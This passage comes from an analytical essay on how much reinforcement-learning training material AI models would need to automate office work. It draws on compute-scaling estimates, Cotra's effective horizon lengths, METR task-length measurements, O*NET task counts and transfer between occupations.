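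In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained an open model with 7.6 billion parameters on 7,500 school maths problems but adjusted only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. Reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy on separate test problems from 76% to 91%. Supervised training on worked answers, also adjusting only 13 numbers, raised it to 83%. During reinforcement learning, the model attempted each problem four times in each of three epochs, so the grades provided at most 90,000 bits, or 11 kilobytes.

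Some of that gain may come from learning to present answers in the expected form, because the same untrained model scores 88.2% on the same test in a second table in the paper. The results on harder problems are more convincing. Across six maths benchmarks, the model averaged 40.3% before training, 50.1% after training 13 numbers and 55.2% after training all its parameters. Training just 13 numbers therefore produced about two thirds of the full improvement. Morris and colleagues suggest that this family of models may have seen similar problems in pretraining, which would explain why it needed so little training.

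The objection is therefore strongest for skills that a model almost has. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* accepts that reinforcement learning provides few bits of information, produces uneven abilities and can't teach something as large as a language from scratch. It gives these limits as the reason for mid-training, an extra stage in which developers continue next-token prediction on text that resembles the work they want done. If mid-training can supply most of the knowledge for an occupation, fewer graded tasks may be enough to make a model good at it. But someone has to find or create the mid-training text, and ordinary web pages contain few complete records of people doing office work.

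### Returns to more compute

Later in October 2025, Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* moved from theory to test scores, relying mainly on OpenAI's two charts of o1's maths scores. In one chart, 100 times as much inference compute (the compute a model uses to answer questions) raises the score from about 20% to 80%. In the other, 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning raises it only from 33% to 66%. Ord takes the second slope to be half the first, so going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times the training compute. A later OpenAI chart supports this estimate: scores rose from 26% to 88% as training compute grew about 10,000-fold across o1 and its successor o3.

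Ord then cites older estimates that 1,000 times as much inference compute improves performance about as much as 100 times as much pretraining compute, which is roughly the increase from one numbered GPT model to the next. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference for the same improvement, matching that step would take a million times as much reinforcement learning compute.

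Early increases in reinforcement learning added little to total training compute because companies started from so little. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and got 18 months of gains from post-training, mainly by scaling up reinforcement learning. But once a company uses as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies its total training compute by 5.5. In an October essay, Ord expected perhaps one more jump in reasoning before the compute required became prohibitive. A month later, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he allowed for "another jump or two" from 10 or 100 times more compute.

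One objection from readers of an online forum where Ord posted *How Well Does RL Scale?* was that reinforcement learning lets models do tasks they could not do before with any amount of extra inference. Ord agreed that reinforcement learning helps models make good use of longer reasoning, but replied that someone then has to pay for that reasoning every time the model runs.

The other objection concerned the link between the two essays. Suppose a model's score rises with the logarithm of compute:

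score = a + b log₁₀ C

If reinforcement learning needs K times as much compute to provide the same information, the score becomes:

score = a + b log₁₀(C/K) = (a − b log₁₀ K) + b log₁₀ C

The curve moves to the right, but its slope is still b. Reaching any given score takes K times as much compute, but each tenfold increase still adds as many points as before. A constant shortage of information therefore can't explain the shallow slope in OpenAI's charts, and Ord accepted this.

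Longer attempts could explain part of the poor return on compute. R1-Zero's responses lengthened roughly linearly with training steps, from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 steps. If length grows in proportion to steps, total compute grows with the square of steps, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many steps. A score that rises with the logarithm of steps would then rise half as fast with the logarithm of compute. The reader who raised the objection also suspected overfitting, since companies had been increasing compute faster than their supply of tasks. If so, part of the poor return comes from a shortage of varied tasks, and adding such tasks would improve it.

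Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that the gains from reinforcement learning come largely from longer outputs, but disputes how long the costs last and how reliable the 10,000-fold figure is. It estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. Scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and 5 million that December, while the cost fell about threefold.

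Epoch AI notes that Ord read the slopes behind the scaling claim from a few points on charts with no numbers on the compute axis. Ord's November paper includes a labelled version of the o1 charts that confirms the 100-fold range, which partly answers this objection. The point about algorithms is harder to answer, because a newer training method had more than twice the slope of GRPO in one study at much lower compute. Epoch AI also thinks that better and more diverse tasks have probably steepened the curve since o1 and o3.

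Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that the company sees scores rise with the logarithm of training time across a wide variety of reinforcement learning tasks, as they did in pretraining. He didn't say how steep the rise is, so his claim is consistent with Ord's charts, which show a shallow straight line on a logarithmic scale.

Results from 2026 suggest that reinforcement learning would continue to produce gains. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 made large gains in coding from a fairly cheap run. Reflection used 10,500 Nvidia GB300 chips for four weeks to generate more than 100 million rollouts. *Beam Model Technical Report* found that abilities kept improving across its tests, including maths and coding, "with no sign of a plateau".

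If all those chips ran throughout, the campaign took about 7 million GPU-hours. Beam's pretraining would have taken about 3 million GPU-hours on slower chips, based on the conversion that Epoch AI applied to Nvidia's model. Reflection had therefore probably passed the point where Ord expected further scaling to become expensive, though its pretraining run was small by frontier standards. With pass-or-fail grading, 100 million rollouts provide at most 12.5 megabytes of information, compared with about 9 terabytes from the pretraining text at 3 bits per token. Beam still improved substantially from reinforcement learning, although the pretraining text provided about 700,000 times as much information.

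Ord's hypothesis about breadth has held up better, because the gains came in areas where developers had supplied tasks. Reflection prepared separate task sets for software engineering, command-line use, maths and science, competitive coding, web search, professional knowledge work and general tool use. Maths and much of coding are unusually easy to grade automatically, since a program can compare an answer or run a test. A program can't check a sales negotiation or a staff appraisal this way, and steep gains in coding don't show that a model would improve at either without training on tasks of that kind.

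## Why longer tasks change the requirement

A sales negotiation can last for months, so even a developer with a reliable grader would wait a long time for each result. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, accounted for this kind of delay in a forecast of AI progress. Her draft report on "biological anchors" used comparisons with the human brain to estimate the compute needed to train a transformative model, meaning one with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. The report was the first systematic attempt to work out how much more training slow feedback would require, though Cotra warned in the post that released it, *Draft report on AI timelines*, that the numbers were still changing.

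### Effective horizon length

Cotra's central term, effective horizon length, is the average amount of experience it takes to tell, with a given level of confidence, whether a small change to a model has made it better or worse. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* quotes the full definition, in which the horizon is longer when grades are infrequent or noisy, when the consequences of actions take time to play out, or when some situations are rare but very important.

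Suppose one version of a model completes 50% of its tasks and a slightly altered version completes 51%. Each version would have to make about 19,000 attempts before a one-point gap exceeded the 95% margin of error. If each task takes a person one hour, the two versions together would do 38,000 hours of work. If each task takes 1,000 hours, they would do 38 million. Real training adjusts all the weights at once instead of testing changes one by one, but noisy results slow it down too.

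Cotra's formula for training compute is:

compute = F × H × K × Pᵅ

F is the compute the model uses per subjective second, which is the time the model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second (three or four words, for text). H is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds, and P is the number of parameters. K × Pᵅ is the number of samples, where the constants K and α come from experiments on how training data should grow with model size. Cotra set α at 0.8. In a comment on nostalgebraist's post about newer measurements, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jacob Hilton pointed out that α now looked closer to 1. For a model 100,000 times larger than existing ones, that change raises the compute tenfold.

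A reader's comment on *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* recalls Cotra's central estimate as using roughly 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, a horizon of 10⁵ subjective seconds (about 28 hours) and 10¹⁴ samples, which multiply to 10³⁵ FLOP. Multiplying just the horizon by the number of samples gives about 320 billion calendar years of experience, whereas Barnett and colleagues estimate 10,000 years of task time.

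According to Epoch AI, Cotra considered the horizon the largest source of uncertainty, and she used three ranges for it.

| Horizon | Range | Midpoint on a logarithmic scale | Median compute | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 10³² FLOP | 15% |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 9 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 30% |
| Long | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | 10³⁷ FLOP | 20% |

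With each step down the table, the typical horizon becomes 1,000 times as long and the median compute rises about 300-fold. The formula alone would give a factor of 1,000, but Cotra adjusted her estimates to reflect other evidence. The remaining 35% of the weight went to other biological comparisons and to the possibility that all of them were too low.

*Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023) tested whether the amount of training really grows in proportion to the horizon. The experiment trained small models from scratch to recognise handwritten digits and varied how many later rewards counted towards each answer. With a longer horizon, the credit for one answer gets mixed up with the results of others, and it takes more samples to average out the noise. The number of samples needed for 99% accuracy roughly followed a straight line:

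samples = a + b × h

Here h is the horizon in steps, a is the number of samples needed to learn the task with immediate feedback, and b × h is the number of extra samples needed because of delay. If a is 1,000 times b, lengthening the horizon from 1 step to 100 adds 10% to the samples, but going from 10,000 steps to 100,000 multiplies them by nine. The paper does not establish whether realistic tasks are ever long enough for delay to dominate. Its digits also arrived in random order, so the models never had to discover a long sequence of actions that worked, which is a large part of the difficulty in real projects.

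### The length of task models can handle

METR, the AI evaluation nonprofit where Cotra now works, measures the length of the tasks that models can complete. It pays professionals to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve predicts success half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the model usually works several times faster than a person.

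This differs from Cotra's similarly named horizon, which describes how slowly feedback arrives during training. The table combines METR's figure for GPT-5 with later figures from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* and Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026).

| Model | When METR published its result | Length of task |
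|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours (95% interval 5 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | May 2026 | At least 16 hours (95% interval 8.5 to 55) |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week |

Faisal gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, and by March she thought it was much too low.

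Measurements are least certain for the longest tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's earlier set took people 16 hours or more, and the completion times for many of the long tasks were estimated, not measured. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented a new round of results for METR in November. The new round added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

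*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data and found that the doubling time barely changed under different assumptions. It also found that a plausible systematic error in the estimates of how long tasks take humans could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere between 17 and 92 hours.

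How much harder tasks become with a tenfold increase in length depends on the starting length. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks taking 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

METR's original tasks mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a program can check the results. METR (2026) notes that most months-long human projects require collaboration, which its tasks don't include. The November results were much weaker on work that calls for more judgement. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, and the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

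### Which assumption failed

Models learned to do multi-hour technical work with far less practice on long tasks than Cotra's medium and long horizons implied. At the midpoint of the medium range, 10¹⁴ samples of nine hours each would be about 100 billion years of experience. Even 10,000 years of task time would be a ten-millionth of that. The comparison is loose because Cotra was estimating the needs of a much larger and more capable model than today's. But if current models have a hundredth as many parameters and need a hundredth as many samples, the estimate is still 100,000 times larger than 10,000 years.

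The assumption that the horizon multiplies every sample turned out to be wrong. Under that assumption, a model would learn even grammar, facts and programming at the pace of its slowest feedback. In practice, pretraining taught models most of this with feedback on every token, and reinforcement learning then built on it with fairly short tasks. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* had partly anticipated this. It estimated that models trained from scratch on the video game Dota 2 needed 100 to 1,000 times as much play as a person, and predicted a smaller gap for pretrained models. Cotra had also allowed for this outcome by giving short horizons a weight of 15%.

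Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, puts most of the blame for the forecast's late date on its estimate of how fast training methods would improve. Cotra expected them to become about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual improvement was about threefold. She had already moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040 in 2022. The retrospective also considers the seconds-long horizon ruled out, because models can already do tasks lasting hours. But this confuses Cotra's horizon with METR's, which measures the length of the tasks a model can finish. A model trained mostly on feedback that arrives within seconds can still finish an hour-long task, so finishing one doesn't show that its training needed a longer horizon.

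Delay may still matter for month-long projects. Some of the skills they require, such as choosing which problem to work on or noticing that a decision in the first week will cause trouble in the fourth, are hard to practise on short tasks, and few texts show people using them from start to finish. In the straight-line formula, a is the training needed when feedback is immediate, and b × h is the additional training needed because of delay. Pretraining has already supplied most of a, so b × h makes up a larger share of what remains.

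### One grade per project

Suppose a developer has 5 million task-hours of training material, or about 570 calendar years. The table shows what this provides at different task lengths, assuming 16 rollouts per task and R1-Zero's 48,000 tokens per task-hour.

| Task length | Tasks | Graded outcomes | Tokens per rollout | Most information from pass-or-fail grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 1,000,000 | 16 million | 240,000 | 2 megabytes |
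| 100 hours | 50,000 | 800,000 | 4.8 million | 100 kilobytes |
| 1,000 hours | 5,000 | 80,000 | 48 million | 10 kilobytes |

Every row uses 3.8 trillion tokens, so the compute is the same except for the extra needed to process long transcripts. But 1,000-hour tasks provide one two-hundredth as many grades as five-hour tasks, and Ord's bits per token fall in the same proportion. Variety also falls, because if the tasks were spread evenly across GDPval's 44 occupations, the developer would have about 22,700 tasks per occupation at five hours each, but only 114 at 1,000 hours each.

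Each grade also provides less information about what went wrong. A failed 1,000-hour attempt may contain thousands of good decisions and one bad one, but with a single final grade, GRPO makes all of them less likely. It then takes many more attempts to separate the bad decision from the good ones.

In the essay published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord quotes the software entrepreneur Steve Newman on training models to manage month-long projects alone: "One bit of learning per month is a slow way to make progress." The month is best read as human working time, about 167 hours. At R1-Zero's ratio, a project of that length would take 8 million tokens, which a model generating 100 tokens a second could produce in less than a day. A company can also run thousands of attempts at once.

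Newman's point is stronger when outside events determine how long a task takes. A negotiator has to wait for the other side to reply, and a marketing team for customers to respond. A simulation can skip the wait, but the model then learns from simulated customers, who may not behave like real ones.

Grading each attempt along the way would provide more information from it. With 20 pass-or-fail milestones, the 80,000 attempts at 1,000-hour tasks would provide 1.6 million grades, twice as many as 100-hour tasks would with one grade per attempt. Attempts would also tie less often, so fewer groups would be wasted. But progress on milestones may not lead to a good result, since a team can meet every deadline and still build a product nobody wants. In his Sequoia Capital talk, Foody said that even a grader for a slide deck has to allow for perhaps ten good approaches and dozens of possible mistakes.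 A month-long project offers many more of both. Foody also said that a model can't reliably write the criteria for its own training, because it might get half of them wrong.

Developers could also split long projects into parts and train on each part separately. Astral Codex Ten observes that the average employee of an AI lab may stay for less than a year, in which case a chain of people with shorter horizons can do valuable long-term work. How well this works depends on the project. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could work on them in parallel. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Someone also has to decide, throughout the project, how to divide it and whether the parts still fit together.

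The most hopeful reply is that skills learned on short tasks carry over to long ones. AI Futures Project points out that Mark Zuckerberg built Facebook over twenty years by programming a website, raising money and hiring people, one stage at a time. On this view, a long project takes ordinary skills plus a few general ones, such as planning, memory and knowing when to change course. Once a model has these, longer projects require few new skills. AI Futures Project therefore expects the step from one second to one day to require more new skills than the step from one year to 100,000 years. If that is right, developers would need some long tasks to teach the general skills, but the number wouldn't have to keep growing as projects get longer.

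### Tasks of 100 hours and more

Foody said that agents mostly aren't trained on tasks that would take a person more than ten hours, and that developers now need tasks of 100 or even 1,000 hours. Mercor already sells some month-long tasks and would gain from that shift.

If Foody is right about current training, GPT-6 Astra's working week is about four times as long as most tasks used to train agents. This is the best available sign that skills carry over to longer tasks, at least in technical work. It isn't conclusive, because OpenAI may have trained the model on longer tasks without publishing them.

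The evidence is much weaker for work whose success takes a long time to confirm. Newsroom America gives the example of choosing a new research direction, and the evaluations that METR's staff found useless are similar. Unless graders can judge such work before the project ends, developers may need long tasks in each field, and the same number of task-hours would then cover far fewer fields.

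## Estimates worked out from lists of occupations and tasks

Counting those fields gives a second way to estimate the amount of training material, one that starts from the work people do instead of a compute budget. The estimator lists the tasks in every occupation, drops those a model can't practise in software, and decides how many training tasks to build for each one that remains:

task-hours = listed tasks × training tasks per listed task × hours per training task

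Foody described the market similarly in the talk that Sequoia Capital published, saying that AI companies have to cover the full range of simulated workplaces, applications and tasks in the economy to automate everything people do on a laptop. An estimate based on that range doesn't depend on how much companies can spend, unlike the compute estimate.

### What O*NET lists

These estimates usually start from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Version 30.2 lists 18,796 tasks across 923 occupations, or about 20 per occupation, according to *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026). Lawyers have 22, including drafting legal documents, interpreting laws for clients and supervising legal assistants. The database also includes workers' survey answers about how important each task is and how often they do it.

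A training task is much narrower than an O*NET task because it is a single instance of one. *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the O*NET task "Write fiction or nonfiction prose" from an instance of it, such as writing the third chapter of a particular novel. O*NET doesn't record how long instances take or how much they differ, so it supplies only the first of the three numbers in the formula.

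The number of tasks on a list is also a poor guide to how people spend their time. By an older measure, language models could help with 44% of a massage therapist's O*NET tasks, such as planning treatments and keeping records. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimate that those tasks take up only 16% of the therapist's working hours. A developer who built the same number of training tasks for every item on the list would give work like record-keeping a larger share of the training than it has of the therapist's hours.

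### Which tasks a model could practise

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, used Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash to score 17,951 O*NET tasks in 894 occupations for how feasible it would be to train a model on them by reinforcement learning. The scoring rubric, developed with experts in reinforcement learning, assumes that training starts from a capable pretrained model and allows for methods that may plausibly arrive within five years.

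The model first classified each task by whether it requires a physical body. It gave a zero to the 43.9% of scored tasks that do, such as washing dishes or laying stone. It scored the other 10,045 from 1 to 10 on each of eight dimensions.

| Dimension | What earns a high score | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | A program can check the result | 5.2 |
| Simulability | Developers can copy the setting cheaply in software | 5.6 |
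| Observability | All the relevant information is available in digital form | 5.8 |
| Variability | Instances are alike and need little breadth of knowledge | 4.4 |
| Decision depth | The task takes few decisions in sequence | 5.4 |
| Feedback | Signals about performance are frequent and specific | 5.9 |
| Tool access | The model can work through code or text commands | 6.6 |
| Tangible output | The task produces something a grader can inspect | 6.6 |

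The RL Feasibility Index rescales the average of the eight scores, S, so that it runs from 0 to 100:

index = (S − 1) / 9 × 100

Tasks that passed the physical test score 52 on average. An occupation's score is the average over all its tasks, including those that score zero, weighted by how important workers say each task is. Data entry keyers score highest, at 76, followed by proofreaders, payroll clerks and order clerks. Forty-seven occupations score zero, including dishwashers, stonemasons and housekeeping cleaners. The average for the broad group of computer and mathematical occupations is 56, compared with 8 for construction.

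Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink compared their results with those of Eloundou and colleagues, who assessed in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023) whether a language model could halve the time each O*NET task takes. Across occupations, the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.91, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Without physical tasks, the correlation drops to 0.38, and against scores from human annotators it is slightly negative. Most of the apparent agreement was therefore about which jobs are physical.

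The two measures still differ for some occupations. Power plant operators and railroad conductors score low on the older measure because they handle little text, but instruments give immediate feedback on much of their work, and software can simulate it. Chief executives and musicians score high on the older measure because a language model can save them time, but their results are hard to grade and their working conditions are hard to simulate.

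The index's scores come from language models, and different models' scores have varied widely on similar exercises. When Yin and colleagues (2026) had three models apply Eloundou and colleagues' rubric, the highest average score was 3.6 times the lowest. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's rubric gives more consistent results, with correlations of at least 0.965 between three models' occupation scores. But models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes, and no one has yet compared the index with the results of real training runs.

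The equal weighting is also questionable. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink call simulability a prerequisite, yet a task that scores 1 on it and 8 on everything else would get an index of 68, not far below the top occupations. Family therapists and mental health counsellors come out above the median occupation, although the rubric lists psychotherapy as an example of work whose results are hard to verify. They probably rank this high because the median occupation involves a lot of physical work.

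The five-year allowance for future methods is also a matter of judgement. Exposure scores involve a similar choice about how much credit to give work that needs software nobody has built yet, and no data can settle it. Mouchel and colleagues found that this choice accounted for most of the difference between their scores and those of Eloundou and colleagues.

The index's main limitation for estimating training material is that it measures how feasible it is to build training tasks, not how many a model would need. Data entry keyers score 76, which means developers could build good training tasks for their work, but work that is easy to grade and hardly varies may need very few. Variability is the dimension most closely related to volume, and it counts for only an eighth of the index. The useful number for this estimate is the count of 10,045 tasks that a model could practise without a body.

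### What public benchmarks cover

Benchmarks roughly show how much of the O*NET list AI developers have turned into concrete assignments. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* uses 29 benchmarks in which models do work instead of answering questions about it. A language model tags each prompt with every O*NET task it matches. Mercor counts a task as covered if at least five prompts match it, and an occupation as covered if at least one of its tasks is.

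By this rule, the benchmarks cover 924 of 18,797 O*NET tasks, or 5%, and 208 of 923 occupations. They cover 29 of 36 computer and mathematical occupations but only 12 of 89 healthcare practitioner occupations. Mercor combines the map with Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' time estimates and finds that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

Mercor sells training data, so it gains if the gaps look large. The 90% includes physical work, which few software benchmarks could test. The covered share would be about 9% if measured against the 10,045 tasks that pass the physical test. Mercor also capped the number of benchmarks per job family and left out those that models have already mastered. It acknowledges that an incomplete list makes coverage look lower than it is. The map covers tests, so it can't show what companies use privately for training.

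Coverage was much higher on a coarser list. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) mapped 43 benchmarks with 72,342 tasks onto a list whose finest level has 41 broad work activities, such as getting information or working with computers. The benchmarks covered 85% of this list. Mercor used different benchmarks, but much of the gap between its 5% and this 85% probably comes from its five-prompt rule and from how finely each list divides up work.

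Wang and colleagues still found large imbalances. Management work is 88% digital but accounts for 1.4% of the benchmark examples, and legal work is 70% digital but accounts for 0.3%. They think benchmark builders choose work that is easy to specify and check.

OpenAI's *GDPval* has the broadest coverage of any benchmark in Wang and colleagues' comparison. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. From each sector, they chose the largely digital occupations with the highest total pay, which gave 44 occupations whose workers together earn $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all, based on work they had done.

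The tasks take an expert seven hours on average, so the whole set is about 9,200 hours of work, or less than five labour-years. Covering all 923 occupations with the same number of tasks per occupation would take about 28,000 tasks, or 97 labour-years of work. That may be enough to test a model across the economy, but training usually takes many more examples than testing.

### From the list to task-hours

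Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink count 10,045 non-physical O*NET tasks but don't convert that count into an amount of training material. As an illustration, if each O*NET task needed 100 training tasks, and each training task would take a person five hours, the total would be about 1 million training tasks and 5 million task-hours, which is 2,500 labour-years or 570 calendar years.

This is an average of about 1,100 training tasks and 2.8 labour-years of practice for each of the 894 occupations. The table varies one factor at a time.

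| Change to the calculation | Training tasks | Task-hours | Labour-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 million | 5 million | 2,500 |
| Only the quarter of O*NET tasks with the highest index scores (about 4,500) | 450,000 | 2.2 million | 1,100 |
| Only the 5,806 O*NET tasks that involve computer use, from Wang and colleagues | 580,000 | 2.9 million | 1,500 |
| 10 training tasks per O*NET task | 100,000 | 500,000 | 250 |
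| 1,000 training tasks per O*NET task | 10 million | 50 million | 25,000 |
| 1.8 hours per training task | 1 million | 1.8 million | 900 |
| 7 hours per training task | 1 million | 7 million | 3,500 |
| 100 hours per training task | 1 million | 100 million | 50,000 |

Epoch AI reports the 1.8-hour figure as the average for APEX-Agents, a Mercor benchmark of office work. The seven-hour figure comes from GDPval, and the 100-hour figure matches the longer tasks that Foody expects developers to need.

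The number of O*NET tasks has the least effect on the total. Even if a model could practise all 17,951, including the physical ones, the total would be 9 million task-hours. The number of training tasks per O*NET task could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, depending on how much practice at one task helps with others. Combining the lowest values in the table gives about 40 labour-years, and the highest give 500,000.

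Real training would probably need fewer tasks than this total, partly because a single assignment often involves several O*NET tasks, which is why Mercor allows more than one tag per prompt. If the average training task covered three O*NET tasks, about 335,000 training tasks would give every O*NET task its 100 examples.

Developers also have little reason to treat all occupations equally. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink note that an environment is a fixed cost that pays off only if people do the task on a large enough scale. Benchmark builders already seem to follow this logic. In Mercor's map, their benchmarks cover lawyers' tasks heavily but barely cover those of legal secretaries and court clerks. Covering just GDPval's 44 occupations, at 20 O*NET tasks each, would take 88,000 training tasks and 220 labour-years.

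### Why a compute budget gives a larger answer

Barnett and colleagues' 10,000 years come to 87.6 million task-hours, about 17 times the illustration's total. Their figure corresponds to about a billion five-minute tasks, while the illustration has a million five-hour tasks. Barnett and colleagues rounded up from 6,000 years to 10,000, and without that rounding the ratio falls to about ten.

The two figures also measure different things. The larger is the task time that a compute budget would allow, and the smaller is the task time needed to cover a list at a chosen density. A company could cover the list and still have most of its compute budget left.

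As before, one pass through 5 million task-hours with 16 rollouts per task would use just under 4 trillion tokens. For a model with 37 billion active parameters, that would take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or a five-hundredth of the 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP budget. Even if the chips ran as inefficiently as they seem to have for R1-Zero, the run would use about a thirtieth of the money. The company could then repeat the tasks, build more of them or train a larger model.

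The illustration would reach 87.6 million task-hours if it assumed about 1,700 training tasks per O*NET task, or if each training task took 87 hours. Neither assumption is absurd, so the gap between the two estimates gives little reason to trust one method over the other.

### Jobs as lists of tasks

The method also assumes that a model able to do every task on the list could do the job. Eloundou and colleagues doubted this about their own scores, warning that if occupations don't really break down into tasks, the analysis "would largely be invalidated" (quoted in Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026, *AI Exposure Scores*). Lund and colleagues think task lists miss tacit knowledge (what people know but can't fully put into words), working relationships and the way one piece of work connects to the next. They note that the models' answers in Yin and colleagues' test differed most for supervisors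 and for jobs that mix mental and physical work, where judgement and relationships matter a lot.

Foody's impression is that 60 or 70% of job tasks involve other people, while about 1% of AI evaluations test this, which points to the same problem. The 1% may be a little low, since about 5% of the benchmark tasks that Wang and colleagues collected come from two benchmarks of social interaction. But their results support Foody's general point, and they don't sell environments. They found that benchmarks barely cover "Interacting with Others", one of the four main categories of work activity in their list.

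O*NET includes work with other people, such as advising clients and supervising assistants, but this work is difficult to turn into training tasks. A written memo of advice is much easier to grade than a conversation with a worried client who leaves out an important fact. If Foody's 60–70% applied to the 10,045 non-physical tasks, about 6,000 to 7,000 of them would need simulated colleagues or customers. The number of training tasks might stay the same, but the environments would be harder to build.

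Even a careful benchmark like GDPval can leave out a lot. Its first version excludes communication between people, tasks that depend heavily on tacit knowledge, and proprietary software. Each prompt also supplies the full context, whereas workers often have to find out what the task is and whether to do it first. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave a model less context, it performed worse.

O*NET doesn't record the order in which people do their tasks either. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) treat a job as a sequence of steps that depend on one another. Their example is a data scientist who defines a question, finds the data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. A model that gets each of these steps right 95% of the time would get all five right 77% of the time, if nobody checked its work between steps.

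Links between steps can also make a job easier to automate. If a model handles several steps in a row, a person needs to check only the last result. It can then make sense to give the model a step that a person would do better, because handing that step back would interrupt the sequence. Demirer and colleagues found evidence of this in records of AI use, where a step was more likely to go to AI when AI also did the steps next to it.

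Training on whole sequences of O*NET tasks may therefore be more useful than training on each task alone. An occupation with 11 non-physical tasks has 110 possible hand-offs from one task to another, though most would never occur. A few long projects could cover the common ones.

Even a complete list of a job's tasks may not stay complete. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that when AI takes over one part of a job, another part becomes the hard one. For example, if a model wrote better podcast questions than Epoch AI's staff, the hard part would become asking good follow-up questions during the conversation. People often discover such obstacles only when they reach them, so forecasts that reduce a job to a few known tasks tend to predict automation too early.

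Epoch AI also notes that models had matched experts on GDPval by February 2026, while AI's economic effects remained small. Skills the models lack could explain this, but so could the time companies take to adopt new tools. A training set built from today's O*NET task list would also need updating, because the list keeps changing. Lund and colleagues counted twelve quarterly updates since 2023 that added, dropped or re-rated tasks.

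How much all this adds to the total depends on whether the missing skills are the same across occupations. Developers could take the accounting and legal tasks they already have and add a simulated manager who changes the deadline halfway through. But knowing which supplier's delivery dates to distrust is specific to one workplace, and often nobody has written it down.

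## How far training on some tasks carries over to others

If a model that practises accounting also gets better at legal work, developers can build fewer legal tasks. The illustration based on O*NET did not include such transfer, so each of the 894 occupations had about 1,100 training tasks of its own, or 1 million in total. Developers would have to build all of them if nothing carried over between occupations, but with strong transfer, tasks from a sample of occupations might be enough. Barnett and colleagues hope for this when they predict a jump like GPT-3's.

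Even weak transfer could shrink the total a great deal if it added up across occupations. Suppose developers build m tasks for each occupation, and a task from a different occupation is worth a fraction t of a task from the right one. The model's practice for any one occupation is then equivalent to:

m × (1 + 893t)

The table shows how many tasks would give every occupation the equivalent of 1,100, at five hours per task.

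| Value of a task from another occupation | Tasks built per occupation | Total tasks | Labour-years of task time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,100 | 1 million | 2,500 |
| 0.1% | 590 | 530,000 | 1,300 |
| 1% | 110 | 100,000 | 250 |
| 10% | 12 | 11,000 | 28 |

At 1%, the total falls tenfold because each occupation benefits from 893 others. Real transfer is less uniform. A model probably learns little from the thousandth task that involves searching through files that it didn't learn from the first hundred, and it won't learn contract law from any number of payroll tasks. Still, across the range in the table, the transfer rate changes the total much more than any disagreement over how many O*NET tasks to count.

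### More attempts, more tasks or more environments

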